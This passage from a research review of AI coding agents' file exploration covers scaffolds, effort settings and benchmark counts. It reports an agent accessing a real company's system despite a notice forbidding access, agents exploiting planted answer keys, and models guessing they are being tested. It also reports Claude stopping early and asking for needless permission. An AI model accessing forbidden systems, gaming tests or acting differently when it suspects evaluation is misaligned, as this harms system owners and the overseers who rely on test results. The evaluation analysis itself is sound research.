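Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. The effect of new information therefore depends on which belief it bears on, and more evidence for something the agent already believes won't change its plan.

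How recently the agent saw a fact also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits into the Mythos 5 run. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work had followed. If ordinary facts lose influence in the same way, an agent that reads widely at the start may no longer respond to much of what it read by the time it acts. Anthropic tested only explicit reminders in a few unusual runs, so applying the result to ordinary facts is speculative.

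Newer models did better on a separate test of biased reasoning, in which an automated grader scored transcripts from 1 (least biased) to 10. The average was about 4 for Mythos 5 and below 2 for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What tests with planted cues can show

Some safety tests plant a temptation, such as a file of passwords the agent should not use, and record whether the agent uses it. An agent that leaves it alone may have decided not to use it, but it may also have never seen it, or seen it without recognizing what it was. In the last two cases, the tester cannot learn from the result how the agent would behave if it did notice.

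The number of runs in which the agent saw the cue therefore matters more than the total. Suppose an agent never uses a planted file in 100 runs. The 95% upper limit on its true rate of misuse after seeing the file is about 3% if it saw the file in every run, but about 14% if it saw the file in only 20. Even 20 may overstate how often the agent noticed the file, because in the planted-answer experiments on SWE-bench, the agent's reasoning showed no sign of most sightings.

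Testers can estimate these losses by logging each sighting and by showing the cue to a fresh copy of the model to check that it's recognisable. They can also add a condition in which the scaffold points out the cue. If the agent still declines the temptation, it probably isn't just failing to notice the cue.

Other tests depend on the agent not finding something, such as an answer key or a sign that the environment is artificial. Even an agent that rarely finds it in a single run is likely to find it at least once over many runs. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b discovered the planted script in 35.5% of single SWE-bench runs, but for 85% of tasks, at least one of ten runs discovered it. Newer models may also look in places where older ones didn't. The SWE-bench team had read many runs before Kahn's report without noticing the leak, possibly because earlier models rarely used it.

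The same caution applies when a model writes that it suspects a test. It may have found a real sign while exploring. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that the repository had been copied from a temporary folder, and reasoned from that about how benchmark makers prepare their tasks. But suspicion can also come from the wording of the task, or from recognising a well-known old bug, before the agent has opened a file. Anthropic notes that models can recognise its simulated tests from messages that are supposed to come from people but read as if a language model wrote them.

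The Mythos 5 incident shows most clearly that a model's suspicion of being tested needn't come from exploring. The model repeatedly called its surroundings simulated while it was connected to the real internet, so counting such remarks would have made it look very good at detecting tests. To find out whether exploration produces the suspicion, a tester could keep the prompt fixed, add or remove signs of a test in the files, and compare how often the model says it might be in one.

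## How tools, settings and task design change the counts

Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 opens 2.8 files per task on SWE-bench Verified. On the same benchmark, *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same 16,758 runs as *TRAJEVAL*, reports averages of 7.8 to 9.5 files viewed per task in three scaffolds. Both studies include GPT-5, so the threefold gap must come from how the researchers ran the agents and counted files, rather than from a change in behaviour between an older model and a newer one.

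### Two counts for GPT-5

The studies define an opened file differently. Li and colleagues count any file whose contents have appeared on screen, while Kim and colleagues take file names from the agent's commands. For SWE-agent, these commands are calls to the file-viewing tool and shell commands such as `cat` and `grep`. For OpenHands, they are calls to the reading tool and any shell command that mentions a file. A command that runs `tests/test_export.py` mentions a file without showing its contents, so this method may count files that the agent never read.

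This could matter a lot in OpenHands, where GPT-5 used the reading tool 952 times in about 500 runs, or roughly twice per task. If the OpenHands average of 9.5 files applies to GPT-5, more than seven of those files must have come from shell commands.

Temporary files probably explain less of the gap. Li and colleagues exclude them, while Kim and colleagues don't mention doing so, so a script that the agent writes and then prints might count in only one of the studies. But GPT-5 created only about 1.3 files per task with SWE-agent's file-creation tool, so most of the gap would remain even if it printed all of them.

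Counting rules can also shift the counts in the opposite direction. If `grep -rn timezone src` prints lines from eight unopened files, all eight count under Li and colleagues' rule, but none count under a rule based on file names in the command.

Differences in tools don't explain most of the gap either. SWE-agent and OpenHands have dedicated tools for viewing files, whereas Li and colleagues used mini-swe-agent, which has only a shell. But LiveSWEAgent also has only a shell, and it averages 7.8 files.

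The choice of models could explain the whole difference, since Kim and colleagues' file counts may be averages over the five models they ran in LiveSWEAgent. If GPT-5 opened 2.8 files per task there, the other four would have to average about nine for the overall average to be 7.8. GPT-5-mini made about as few tool calls as GPT-5, so if it also opened 2.8 files, the three Qwen models would have to average about 11. That is plausible because they made about three times as many calls as GPT-5.

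One unusual model can greatly shift an average. The eight models that Li and colleagues tested opened an average of 4.8 files per task, but the average drops to 3.0 without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which opened 17.3.

The counts also depend on whether a study includes failed runs. GPT-5 opened an average of 2.15 files on the tasks it solved, and more than half of those solutions involved a single file. Since it solved 65% of the tasks, it must have opened about 4.1 files on average on the ones it failed. Counting only successful runs would therefore make its exploration look narrower.

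Averaging over several models is the most likely main cause of the disagreement, and the counting rule may add to it in OpenHands. Kim and colleagues released their measurements for each run, so anyone could check this by averaging the GPT-5 runs separately.

### The same model in different scaffolds

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scaffolds change what a model does, in a larger comparison of 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified, mostly from public leaderboard submissions. The runs cover 126 combinations of model and scaffold, across 43 scaffolds. Three of the models appeared in six to eight scaffolds each, which made it possible to compare scaffolds on the same model.

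For each of the three models, the researchers ranked the runs on several features of behaviour, such as the share of actions spent exploring, editing or testing. They then calculated how much of the variation in rank the scaffold accounted for. The scaffold's median share across features was 78% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 56% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most differences between scaffolds remained when the researchers compared runs on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't explain this result.

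In this study, "exploration" is the share of all actions that are listing, searching or reading. It isn't a count of files, and it leaves out `git` commands, which the researchers classify as utilities, so searching the version history would not raise an agent's score.

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a feature that goes with success in one scaffold also does so in others. They compared solved and failed runs within each combination of model and scaffold, using the rank-biserial correlation, r. For a solved run and a failed run picked at random, r is the probability that the solved run has the lower value of the feature minus the probability that it has the higher one. The table shows how many of 119 combinations had a positive or negative r; the rest showed no measurable direction.

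| Feature | Lower value goes with success | Higher value goes with success | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 | +0.320 |
| Share of actions spent exploring | 61 | 44 | +0.018 |
| Share of actions spent editing | 60 | 42 | +0.026 |
| Share of turns with errors | 47 | 48 | +0.006 |
| Share of actions spent testing | 29 | 55 | −0.036 |

Solved runs tend to be shorter almost everywhere. The pooled r of 0.320 means that when a solved run is compared with an unsolved one, the solved run is shorter about 66% of the time. It has the lower exploration share about 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

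Successful runs spend a larger share of their actions exploring in some set-ups and a smaller share in others. The 61 to 44 split alone doesn't show this, since the table counts a tiny effect the same as a large one and the split could come from random variation around zero. But Ma and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation in the exploration effect comes from real differences between set-ups rather than sampling noise. A rule such as "good agents explore more", learned from one scaffold, could therefore be wrong for another.

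The study can't establish that scaffolds cause these reversals. Scaffold labels explain 35% of the variation in the exploration effect, but randomly shuffled labels explain 33% on average because there are so many of them. The result for run length is much stronger, at 64%. Most scaffolds also appeared with models from only one family. Each combination of scaffold and model solved a different set of tasks, so task difficulty could account for some of the reversals.

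The choice of model sometimes matters more than the choice of scaffold. Among agents that produce long runs and keep exploring throughout, differences between model families were larger than differences between scaffolds in 12 of 18 comparisons. This matters when comparing newer agents on long tasks.

Naming the scaffold isn't enough to reproduce a result, because each scaffold involves many design choices. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions, and finds that they combine basic components in varying degrees instead of falling into a few distinct types. Even one component can change the counts, as with the editing tool that lowered follow-up on planted answers. Scaffolds also change over time. The mini-swe-agent runs that Ma and colleagues collected span versions 0.0.0 to 1.17.2, so some apparent differences between models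 may come from scaffold updates.

### Reads per edit in Claude Code

In early 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed Claude Code logs and in early April filed a GitHub issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" (VibeCodeHQ, *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*). The logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, or about 34 calls per session.

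Laurenzo found that the average number of code reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, citing The Register. Laurenzo concluded that Claude had moved away from a "research-first" approach, LeadDev reported. Another sign came from a script that checked for Claude stopping too early, asking for unnecessary permission or avoiding responsibility for problems. It found no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

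The ratio of reads to edits could have fallen because Claude read 70% less while making the same number of edits, or because it read the same amount and made 3.3 times as many edits. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how much less Claude read. Claude also began rewriting whole files more often, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because making fewer, larger edits would raise the ratio. The ratio also doesn't show whether Claude opened fewer distinct files or just returned less often to ones it had already seen.

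Laurenzo's analysis estimated that the depth of thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. A change in February had hidden the model's thinking from the display, and locally stored logs no longer contained the thinking text. Cherny said this had probably affected the analysis. He also listed two changes that did affect thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived on 9 February with a mode in which the model decides how long to think, and the default reasoning effort later dropped to medium.

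Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as having made the effort change quietly, while an Anthropic spokesperson said it was in the changelog. On 23 April, the company published a fuller explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It blamed three changes to the product:

| Started | Change | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort lowered from high to medium | 7 April |
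| 26 March | In sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | New instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | 20 April |

Laurenzo's issue came before the third change. The bug was only about a week old by then, and because it made Claude forgetful, it might have increased re-reading. Of the three changes, lower effort is therefore the most plausible cause of the fall in reads per edit.

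It can't be the whole explanation if the decline began in February, as the issue's title implies. The main change that month was the release of Opus 4.6, which had a new way of deciding how long to think. The fall in reading may therefore be partly due to the new model, though the company's explanation named only changes to the product.

The missing thinking text is a serious problem for the estimate of thinking depth but not for the reading figure, because reads and edits are tool calls, which remained in the logs. The fall in that figure was therefore probably real in these sessions, but they came from one user's work. Laurenzo described that work as very consistent, which makes a change in the type of work a less likely explanation. But a project can move from investigating problems to building features, which usually needs more edits for each file read.

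Anthropic's explanation contains no counts of files read. Running the same tasks with Opus 4.6 at high and medium effort and counting the files read would show how much the effort setting mattered. An effect on reading would not be surprising, since lower effort had already reduced how often gpt-oss-120b followed up on planted answers.

Changes like these could easily mislead anyone tracking an agent's behaviour over time. Anthropic says most users stayed on medium effort after the default changed, so data from ordinary users would have shifted in March even for people who never touched a setting. A researcher calling the model directly through the API would have seen no change on 4 March, because the API wasn't affected.

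Instructions can also have unexpected effects. The 25-word limit had nothing to do with opening files, and several weeks of internal testing found no problems with it. But on one test in a later, broader set, it lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This doesn't show that the models read less, but it is a good reason to publish the whole system prompt with a breadth score, not just the parts about exploration.

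### Telling an agent its budget

A limit on tool calls can affect exploration by stopping a run early. It can also change how the agent works before it reaches the limit, but only if the agent knows the limit.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that search the web. They gave each agent two tools, one that returned search results with short excerpts and one that opened a page in full. Each tool had its own budget, and the run ended when the agent used up either budget or gave an answer.

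They then added Budget Tracker, which after every tool response shows the agent how many calls of each kind it has used and how many it has left. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Budget per tool | Budget shown to agent | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
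| 30 | no | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| 100 | no | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |
| 10 | yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% |

Raising the hidden budget from 10 to 30 more than doubled the number of pages opened. The agent used up its searches much faster than its page visits, so the search limit probably ended many runs before it had opened any pages. Raising the budget further to 100 barely changed the agent's behaviour, because by then it usually stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck.

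Showing the agent a budget of 10 raised pages opened by 82% but searches by only 8%. Counting only searches would therefore have missed most of the change. The agent with the visible budget of 10 opened fewer pages than the one with a hidden budget of 100, but answered about as many questions correctly.

Budget Tracker gives the agent advice as well as information. It starts with guidance on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and each update includes the instruction to "Make the best use of the available resources." Some of the extra exploration may therefore come from the advice. Testing a version that showed only the numbers would separate the two effects.

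The experiment used web pages and a model from 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coding agents. But if two researchers set the same limit and only one told their agent about it, they could plausibly get quite different breadth scores.

### What a breadth score should state

Some tasks require agents to work with more files. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that the reference fix changes an average of 1.2 files in SWE-bench Verified, 5.4 in 25 selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 7.2 in 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark with longer repairs. Reproducing the average DeepSWE fix would mean changing more than twice as many files as GPT-5 opened per task in Li and colleagues' study, not counting any files read for background. The same bugs can also require more reading if researchers rearrange the repository, as Li and colleagues did in another part of their study.

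Harder tasks often come with other changes. *SWE-Touch* allowed 100 steps for its main set of tasks and 500 for the harder ones. If an agent opened more files on the harder set, the cause could be the harder tasks, the higher step limit or both.

A breadth score is therefore hard to interpret without at least seven pieces of information. The right-hand column gives them for Li and colleagues' GPT-5 figure of 2.83 files.

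| Condition | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | name and version | mini-swe-agent |
| Tools | every available tool, including subagents | shell only |
| System prompt | full text, with any advice to explore | same prompt for every model |
| Effort | the actual setting, since defaults change | not listed among the run settings |
| Step limit | the limit, and whether the agent knows it | 250 steps |
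| Task set | which tasks, and whether failed runs count | SWE-bench Verified, solved and unsolved |
| Counting rule | what counts as opening a file, and what is excluded | distinct files with contents shown; no temporary files, generated logs or version-control data |

Researchers who report an average over several models also need to list the models, preferably with a separate figure for each. If a new model arrives with a new scaffold, they can also run the old model in the new scaffold. The change in the old model's score then shows the effect of the scaffold, and the gap between the two models in the new scaffold shows how they compare there. The result might still differ in another scaffold, so a claim that a model explores more broadly in general needs a comparison in at least two scaffolds.

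## Whether newer models explore more

Some models from 2025 and early 2026 seem to explore more than their predecessors, but there is no good evidence of a steady rise since then. Few published comparisons of older and newer models keep the tasks, scaffold and effort level the same. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides, and the best file counts cover only eight models, mostly from different makers.

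### What the makers report

In its 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5, OpenAI describes the model as thorough by default when gathering context, and suggests ways to limit this. Developers can lower the reasoning effort, which reduces how deeply the model explores. They can also tell it to stop searching once it can name the exact content to change, or allow it at most two tool calls. OpenAI adds that GPT-5 reads configuration files such as `package.json`, which lists the packages a project uses, without special prompting.

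Before GPT-5's release, Cursor tested it with a system prompt containing instructions to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. These instructions had worked well with older models that needed the encouragement, but GPT-5 often responded to them by searching repeatedly on small tasks, even when it already knew enough to answer. Cursor found that GPT-5 made better decisions about when to use its tools after the wording was softened.

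This suggests that GPT-5 explores more readily than older models, but it might instead follow instructions more closely. OpenAI says GPT-5 follows prompts with "surgical precision", and a model that follows "be thorough" literally will search a lot even if it wouldn't by default. Running the old and new models without the instruction would have distinguished between the two explanations. Repeated searches also don't necessarily turn up new files.

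Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly says that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, explores more at the start of a task than earlier models, especially at higher effort, and may gather extensive context without being prompted. Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6*, a tutorial for users, also mentions gathering context for complex tasks. Old prompts may account for some of the extra exploration, because Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts and can overuse tools if a prompt pushes tool use. The fall in reads per edit in Stella Laurenzo's Claude Code logs is also evidence against the claim, although lower default effort may explain that fall.

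Two months later, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 instead calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more. It advises developers who want more searching or file reading to explain when and why to do it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that Opus 4.8 also favors reasoning over tool calls, but uses tools substantially more at high and extra-high effort.

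The next generation doesn't show a clear trend either. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that at higher effort the model can gather more context than routine work needs. It also reports that Fable 5 finds more bugs than Opus 4.8, including when it searches repository history, but this finding doesn't show how often the model searches there. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* notes that at low effort, Fable 5.1 searches less often than Fable 5 and relies more on what it remembers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* doesn't address exploration directly.

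| Model | Searching and reading | Use of subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | more exploration at the start than earlier models | strong tendency to use them, even where one search would do |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | fewer tool calls than Opus 4.6 | fewer by default |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | prefers reasoning to tool calls, except at higher effort | fewer by default |
| Claude Opus 5 | no direct statement | more readily than earlier models |
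| Claude Fable 5 | can gather too much context at higher effort | more readily than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | fewer searches than Fable 5 at low effort | no general comparison |

Anthropic's summary of how Claude Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models includes effort and delegation to subagents, but not searching or reading.

OpenAI's remarks on later models are harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, GPT-5.2 structures its work more deliberately than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which could mean that it reads more or just that it plans more. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as efficient and direct by default, and recommends stopping rules for work that involves gathering evidence. An efficient model might open fewer files, or it might just write shorter answers.

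The warnings about too much exploration are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a habit that raises its customers' costs. But none of these remarks includes a count of the files read. A "tool call" can be an edit or a test run, so a model that makes fewer calls hasn't necessarily read less. The remark about Fable 5.1 seems mainly about looking up facts, since Anthropic's suggested fix is to instruct the model to search for unfamiliar or fast-changing names.

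Each statement also compares a model only with earlier ones, often just its immediate predecessor. If Opus 4.6 explored much more than Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 slightly less than Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7 would still explore more than Opus 4.5. The guides don't include the size of each change, so readers can't combine the changes into a trend.

At the same time, Claude Code raised its default effort level to extra-high for Opus 4.7, and users who had never chosen a level moved to it automatically. The higher effort probably counteracted the model's tendency to make fewer tool calls, so users may have noticed little change in how much it read.

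### Eight models in one scaffold

Li and colleagues' counts, published in May 2026, allow a much better comparison because every model had the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, scaffold and prompt. The researchers counted the files whose contents appeared on screen, including in search results. They then altered the repositories so that fixing the same bugs required more reading, and ran the models again.

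| Model | Year | Files opened, original | Files opened, altered | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 1.69 | 7.10 | 38.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2.83 | 7.04 | 65.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 4.66 | 14.32 | 70.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 17.32 | 24.94 | 70.6% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 2.20 | 6.76 | 75.2% | 63.2% |
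| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2026 | 4.66 | 26.90 | 69.2% | 42.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2026 | 2.24 | 6.92 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 2.52 | 11.90 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Average | | 4.77 | 13.24 | 66.8% | 49.8% |

On the original tasks, the 2026 models opened an average of 5.8 files and the 2025 models 3.1, but the increase is due to one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without it, the 2026 average is 2.9. Three of the five 2026 models opened fewer files than GPT-5, and two of those three solved more tasks than any other model in the study.

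Gemini's count may partly reflect how it searches, because a single broad search could add a dozen files that the agent never opened separately.

Comparing two models from the same maker removes some of the differences unrelated to model generation. GPT-5 opened 1.7 times as many files as GPT-4.1 on the original tasks. Agents tend to open more files on tasks they fail, but failures don't explain this increase. GPT-5 averaged 2.15 files on the tasks it solved, which is more than GPT-4.1 averaged over all tasks. However, GPT-5 reasons before it acts and GPT-4.1 doesn't, so the gap may come from reasoning rather than a general trend between generations.

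The two Qwen models show the opposite pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released about two months after Qwen3-Coder-Next, opened 46% fewer files on the original tasks but solved almost as many of those tasks. The models belong to different product lines, so this isn't a clean comparison of successive versions either. Because the two pairs show opposite patterns, they are weak evidence for any general trend.

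### What the altered repositories add

The alterations are easiest to follow in the export example, where `dates.py` contains part of the bug. Li and colleagues' method would change that project in three ways:

1. It would rename `dates.py` and put a folder called `dates` in its place, with a small wrapper file that loads the renamed file. Nearby, it would add decoys that look like the real file but differ in small details.
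2. Where `dates.py` imports a standard library such as `json`, the import would now pass through a chain of four extra files.
3. Constants in `dates.py`, such as a time offset, would move to separate data files.

The program still does the same thing after the changes. Li and colleagues checked this by running the existing tests, and they also confirmed that the developers' fix still worked.

Every model opened more files in the altered repositories and solved fewer tasks. The gap between the two generations nearly disappeared, with GPT-4.1 opening 7.10 files and GPT-5 opening 7.04.

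Much of the increase must come from the layout. An agent that used to see everything relevant in one file may now need the wrapper, the renamed file and at least one data file, and it may open some decoys before the right one. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 all averaged about seven files, which may be about how many the new layout requires even when an agent explores little. If so, the equal counts for the two OpenAI models reflect the repositories more than each model's tendency to explore.

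Although GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 opened equal numbers of files, GPT-5 solved 49.0% of the altered tasks and GPT-4.1 only 18.2%. The models may have opened different files, which the count would not show because it includes decoys as well as the real files. Or they may have opened similar files and understood them differently. Measuring each model's recall against a reference context would help distinguish these explanations.

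Li and colleagues also made new tasks from the altered repositories, such as restoring a missing link in an import chain or identifying which of several similar files the program uses. The average success rate on these tasks and the multi-file bug fixes combined was 25.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 41.4%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 39.8%, and both opened more files than average on the altered bug fixes. MiniMax-M2.7, the best model on the original bug fixes, solved only 14.8%. Broad reading may therefore help more when a task depends on how files fit together. However, Qwen3-Coder-Next opened the most files on the altered bug fixes and solved only 22.6% of the new tasks.

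GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both spent a larger share of their steps exploring before their first edit on these tasks. They also became more likely to follow one search or read with another, and less likely to move on to an edit. Li and colleagues call this "exploration drift". A newer model that opened more files because of this drift would not be exploring better.

When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general description of the kinds of alteration made to the layout, without naming the files that mattered for a particular task, its success at restoring import chains rose from 11.1% to 81.9%. They conclude that the agent's main difficulty is working out the structure from what it has read. That is plausible, but the description also included the `proxy_` prefix used in the import files' names, so it helped the agent decide which files to open as well as how to interpret them.

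### Using GPT-5 to connect two studies

*ContextBench* and Li and colleagues' study both tested GPT-5 with the same scaffold but on different tasks, so GPT-5 can serve as a rough baseline for comparing older and newer models. In *ContextBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro read about 200 lines per task and GPT-5 about 700. In Li and colleagues' study, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro opened six times as many files as GPT-5. Relative to GPT-5, Google's models therefore seem to have gone from reading far fewer lines to opening far more files.

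This apparent change is larger than the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but the evidence for it is less direct. Counting lines is different from counting files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have read a few lines from each of many files. The tasks and counting rules also differed. Running both Gemini models on the same tasks would be an easy way to check.

The same comparison shows no obvious jump in exploration for Anthropic's Sonnet models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about 60% as many lines as GPT-5 in *ContextBench*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened about 78% as many files as GPT-5 in the later study. One study counted lines and the other counted files, which could easily account for the difference between the two percentages.

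### When agents start editing

An agent that explores more might take longer to make its first edit. In nilenso's data from SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts editing about 35% of the way through a run and GPT-5 about 50%. From this, nilenso concludes that Claude edits early and works things out as it goes, while GPT reads first and then tries to fix everything in one go.

But the runs have different lengths, so multiplying each percentage by the average number of steps shows roughly at which step the first edit happens. The table also includes nilenso's figures for newer models in Pi, a scaffold whose sessions the programmer Mario Zechner publishes.

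| Model and scaffold | Runs | Average steps | First edit, share of run | First edit, approximate step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent | 730 | 77.5 | 35% | 27 |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 730 | 59.5 | 50% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Pi | 49 | 30.9 | 47% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, Pi | 77 | 40.6 | 63% | 26 |

On the benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 start editing after a similar number of steps. The percentages differ mainly because Sonnet takes about 50 steps after its first edit, while GPT-5 takes about 30. Sonnet spends many of these steps checking its work, with about three verification steps per edit, compared with about one for every three edits for GPT-5.

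The estimate of when GPT-5 made its first edit may be a little high. About 20% of its steps were failed tool calls, most notably requests for an editing tool that exists in Codex but not in SWE-agent, and nilenso left failed calls out of the timing. Removing a fifth of GPT-5's steps would put its first edit near step 24, slightly earlier than Sonnet's. Either way, the step counts don't show that GPT-5 explored for much longer before editing.

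The newer models begin editing later as a share of the run but earlier in steps, so the apparent trend depends on the measure. Neither measure is strong evidence about the models, because almost everything else changed too. In the opening prompt, Zechner tells the agent to read all related code files in full and to wait for approval before implementing anything. nilenso suggests that this prompt delays the first edit. Zechner also steers the agent during the session, which may save it some work.

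### Why a better model might open fewer files

A better model may open fewer files to find the right one. If each file it opens has an independent chance p of being right, it opens 1/p files on average. Raising p from 25% to 75% cuts this from four files to about 1.3. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which advanced models correctly named the faulty file in up to 76% of cases without seeing how the repository was organised, so a short search is realistic on this benchmark.

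Some of that accuracy may come from memory, because the projects in SWE-bench are public and a newer model may have learned more about them in training. It would then open fewer files than in a private repository of the same size. The altered repositories partly guard against this, because a remembered path leads to a wrapper instead of the code.

After finding the right file, an agent may open others to check what depends on it. It therefore helps to divide the count into two parts:

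files opened = files opened to find the right place + files opened to understand or check it.

An agent that guesses better where a bug is will open fewer files to find it, but a more careful agent could open more files to check its fix. Suppose an older agent opens four files to find a bug and one more to check the fix, while a newer agent opens one file to find the bug and four more to check the fix. Both open five files, but the newer agent is more likely to notice if its fix breaks something else. A researcher could measure the two stages separately by counting the files opened up to and including the first one that the developers' fix changed, and then the files opened after it.

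A model can also reason about code instead of reading it. It might infer what a function does from its name and inputs, where an older model would open the file. This saves a step when the inference is right, but it can miss unusual code. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's preference for reasoning gives better results in many cases, which doesn't rule out worse results in others.

Delegation could change the counts even if the total amount of reading stayed the same. According to Anthropic's guides, Opus 4.6 uses subagents heavily, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 use fewer, and Opus 5 delegates readily again. A study that logged only the main agent could therefore find less reading by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 than by Opus 4.7 and 4.8, when the only difference was how much of the reading subagents did.

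Finally, differences between models are hard to see on easy tasks. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5 opened three files or fewer in 88.0% of the tasks it solved. If one file is usually enough, a careful model and a careless one will often open the same number of files. Tasks that require evidence from several files, or from sources such as logs and configuration, would show differences better.

### A fair test across generations

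A fair test would use at least three successive models from one maker, since two are not enough to show a trend. All would run in the same simple scaffold, with no advice to explore and with subagents either switched off or fully logged.

Running both older and newer models in their maker's own product would not be enough to keep the conditions the same, because the product may prompt them differently. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Claude Code can also add an instruction about delegation when it runs Opus 5. A researcher would have to set the full prompt by hand and check that the product doesn't add anything for particular models.

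A neutral scaffold can also put some models at a disadvantage, as GPT-5's failed calls in SWE-agent show. Repeating the test in a second scaffold, with editing tools suited to the models, would show whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

Two models set to the same effort level may not think the same amount. Anthropic warns that the same level can produce different amounts of thinking in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, and it defaults to medium effort, while Opus 5 defaulted to high. Running both at medium would therefore not hold thinking constant, and running both at their defaults would change the effort level as well as how much thinking each level produces.

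The best way to test whether newer models explore more is to run every model at every effort level and plot files opened against tokens used. If the newer model opens more files at the same token count, it devotes more of its work to exploration. A separate comparison at default settings would show what most users get, and its result could differ.

The tasks should come from private or very recent projects, so that models can't rely on memory. They should vary in difficulty and include some where the decisive fact is in a log, a configuration file or the version history. The results should include recall and separate counts for each kind of source, so that readers can distinguish broader exploration from aimless reading.

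Each model should attempt every task several times, and the comparison should be made within tasks. For each task, the researcher subtracts the older model's average file count from the newer model's, then averages these differences over all T tasks. If each model makes k independent runs per task, the standard error of the result is

√((σ_b² + 2σ_w²/k) / T).

Here σ_b is how much the true difference varies from task to task, and σ_w is how much the count varies when one model repeats the same task (assumed equal for both models). Suppose σ_b is two files, σ_w is three and there are 100 tasks. If each model runs each task once, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 files. With five runs, it is about 0.5. A gap of 1.1 files, like the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, would be detectable either way, but a gap of 0.7 would be detectable only with repeated runs.

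A few runs that open 50 files can greatly raise the average number of files opened, so the researcher should also report the median and the share of runs that open only one file. Comparing the models on tasks they both solve would also help, because it excludes the long searches that often come with failure. But those tasks are easier than average, so the results can't replace a comparison across all tasks.

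This kind of test becomes harder to run over time because companies withdraw old models. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. Anyone who has saved the weights can still run old versions of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. For closed models, researchers could run a fixed set of tasks on each new release and publish the complete logs, including those of subagents. Others could then apply new counting rules to a model even after its maker withdraws it.

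## What reinforcement learning does to exploration

A new model differs from its predecessor in size, data and training, so comparing released models can't show why exploration changed. Researchers can study one possible cause, reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, by measuring how a single model explores as it trains. In published studies, this training made coding agents read more before editing, but made some search and game-playing agents explore less. Differences in rewards, limits and training tasks probably explain much of this contrast.

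### How a reward for the result reaches a file read

During training, a model attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt, typically 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares runs on the same task. The advantage of run i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

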